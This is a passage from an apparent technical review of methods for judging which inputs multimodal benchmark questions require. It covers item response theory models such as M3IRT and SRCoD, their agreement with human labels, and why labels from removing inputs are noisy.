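*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) broadly confirmed the patterns with 20 models on six benchmarks. The study used the same estimator and a similar kind of noise, so its results are stronger evidence that the calculation is reliable than that the interpretation is right. It also applied a version of the method to three models that take video and sound, keeping the question fixed. Even on questions that the dataset marks as needing both, most of the information came from the video or the sound separately, and the video contributed more.

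### Estimating what each question needs

The measures so far describe how a model behaves, but benchmark makers also want to know which inputs each question requires. Some researchers estimate this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every question. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

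P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)).

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models, and σ turns any number into a probability.

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, divide each of these quantities into parts. A model's ability becomes

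θ = base + image part + text part + cross-modal part.

The image part counts only when the model gets the image, the text part only when it gets the text, and the cross-modal part only when it gets both. A question's difficulty is a base value minus the help from each input and the extra help from having both. The researchers call this extra help "cross-modal difficulty", although a higher value means that having both inputs makes the question easier. Their main version, M3IRT, estimates the parts from 24 models' answers with both inputs, only the image, only the text, or neither.

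The test of M3IRT combined questions from MMMU, MathVista (mathematics with diagrams) and SEED-Bench with an equal number of bad questions made by swapping images or text. M3IRT then selected a small set of questions intended to rank the models in the same order as the original benchmark. On MMMU, the rank correlation was 0.8 with 1% of the questions, or about 18. When M3IRT selected half of all the questions, 24% of those selected were bad, compared with the 50% expected from random selection.

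This shows that the method can save a lot of testing and avoid many broken questions. It is weaker evidence that the method correctly identifies what ordinary questions require, because a question with a random image is usually much worse than one with an unintended clue in its wording. The original ranking is also an odd standard for this purpose, since it includes any points the models earned on questions answerable from the text alone.

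Uebayashi and colleagues made a more direct check by asking nine people to answer 200 questions from each benchmark with both inputs or only one. They compared the estimated cross-modal difficulty with how much better people did with both inputs than with one. The correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, about 0.08 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista. Even with both inputs, people answered 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions correctly, so those two correlations are weak evidence of what a competent person would need. But even the SEED-Bench result suggests that a question can require both inputs for a model and not for a person, or the reverse.

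Zhang and colleagues made a larger comparison with people in October 2026, when they introduced SRCoD. This method first estimates each question's redundant, unique and synergistic information from the question and its correct answer. It then adjusts the estimate to fit the answers of 14 models under the same four conditions. The models' answers count for more when the first estimate is unclear.

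SRCoD calculates four scores for each question from the fitted probabilities of a correct answer. The synergy score, for example, is the probability with both inputs minus the higher of the two probabilities with one input. The text score is the probability with only the text minus the higher of the probabilities with only the image and with neither input. The highest score determines the question's label.

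Zhang and colleagues compared labels from several methods with human labels for 3,000 questions. The methods included raw differences in accuracy between the conditions, which are the basis of most removal tests, but not EMAP, the Perceptual Score or MM-SHAP. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four labels | 25.1 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
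| Information estimate alone | 46.4 | 26.5 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| Raw accuracy differences | 35.3 | 50.3 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary item response theory | 50.7 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 46.2 |
| M3IRT | 57.0 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 55.8 |
| SRCoD | 60.7 | 54.8 | 68.5 | 61.3 |

SRCoD did best on all three benchmarks, and its 5.5-point lead over M3IRT is too large to be due to the choice of questions. Its results still differed from human judgments on almost four questions in ten. Raw accuracy differences did not match human judgments on almost six in ten, although they did slightly better than M3IRT on MMMU.

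### Labels that come from removing inputs

The 41.5% is a reason not to label individual questions by subtracting one accuracy from another. Such labels depend partly on chance. If 14 models guess independently among four options, the share that guess correctly typically varies by about 12 percentage points from question to question, and the difference between two such shares varies even more. These errors partly cancel out in an average over a thousand questions, but not in the label for a single question.

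Giving a question a single label can also hide a mixture of contributions. Suppose models answer a question correctly 25% of the time with neither input, 30% with the image, 60% with the text and 90% with both. The question's text score is 60 − 30 = 30 points, and its synergy score is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Because the two scores are equal, a tiny change in either would decide whether the question is labelled as answerable from the text or as needing both inputs.

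The labels also depend on the models' abilities. Zhang and colleagues warn that poor interpretation of molecular diagrams can make questions look more synergistic than they are, and that difficulty with certain tables can make the image look less useful. When they tested SRCoD's labels on model families left out of the fitting, the expected patterns appeared in all 16 comparisons. For example, on questions labelled synergistic, accuracy was 11 to 23 points higher with both inputs than with the better single input. The labels therefore predict other models' average behaviour over a group of questions, which is much easier than labelling each question correctly.

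The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, because they also come from removing inputs. Zhang and colleagues count an input as sufficient if at least three of five people answer correctly with it alone. If all five guess independently, this happens about 10% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. A question that needs both inputs gets the right label only if guessing falls short of that threshold for each input, which would happen about 80% of the time with four options but only 25% of the time with two. Some ScienceQA questions have only two options. Some of the disagreements between SRCoD and people may therefore be errors in the human labels.

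Other disagreements may not be errors, since models have learned some facts that most people don't know. Human labels are more relevant for judging whether a question tests what its author intended, and model labels for judging whether a model could have answered correctly without the image. Benchmark makers could support both uses by publishing each question's accuracy under all four conditions, along with the number of options and either the names of the models or the number of people who answered.
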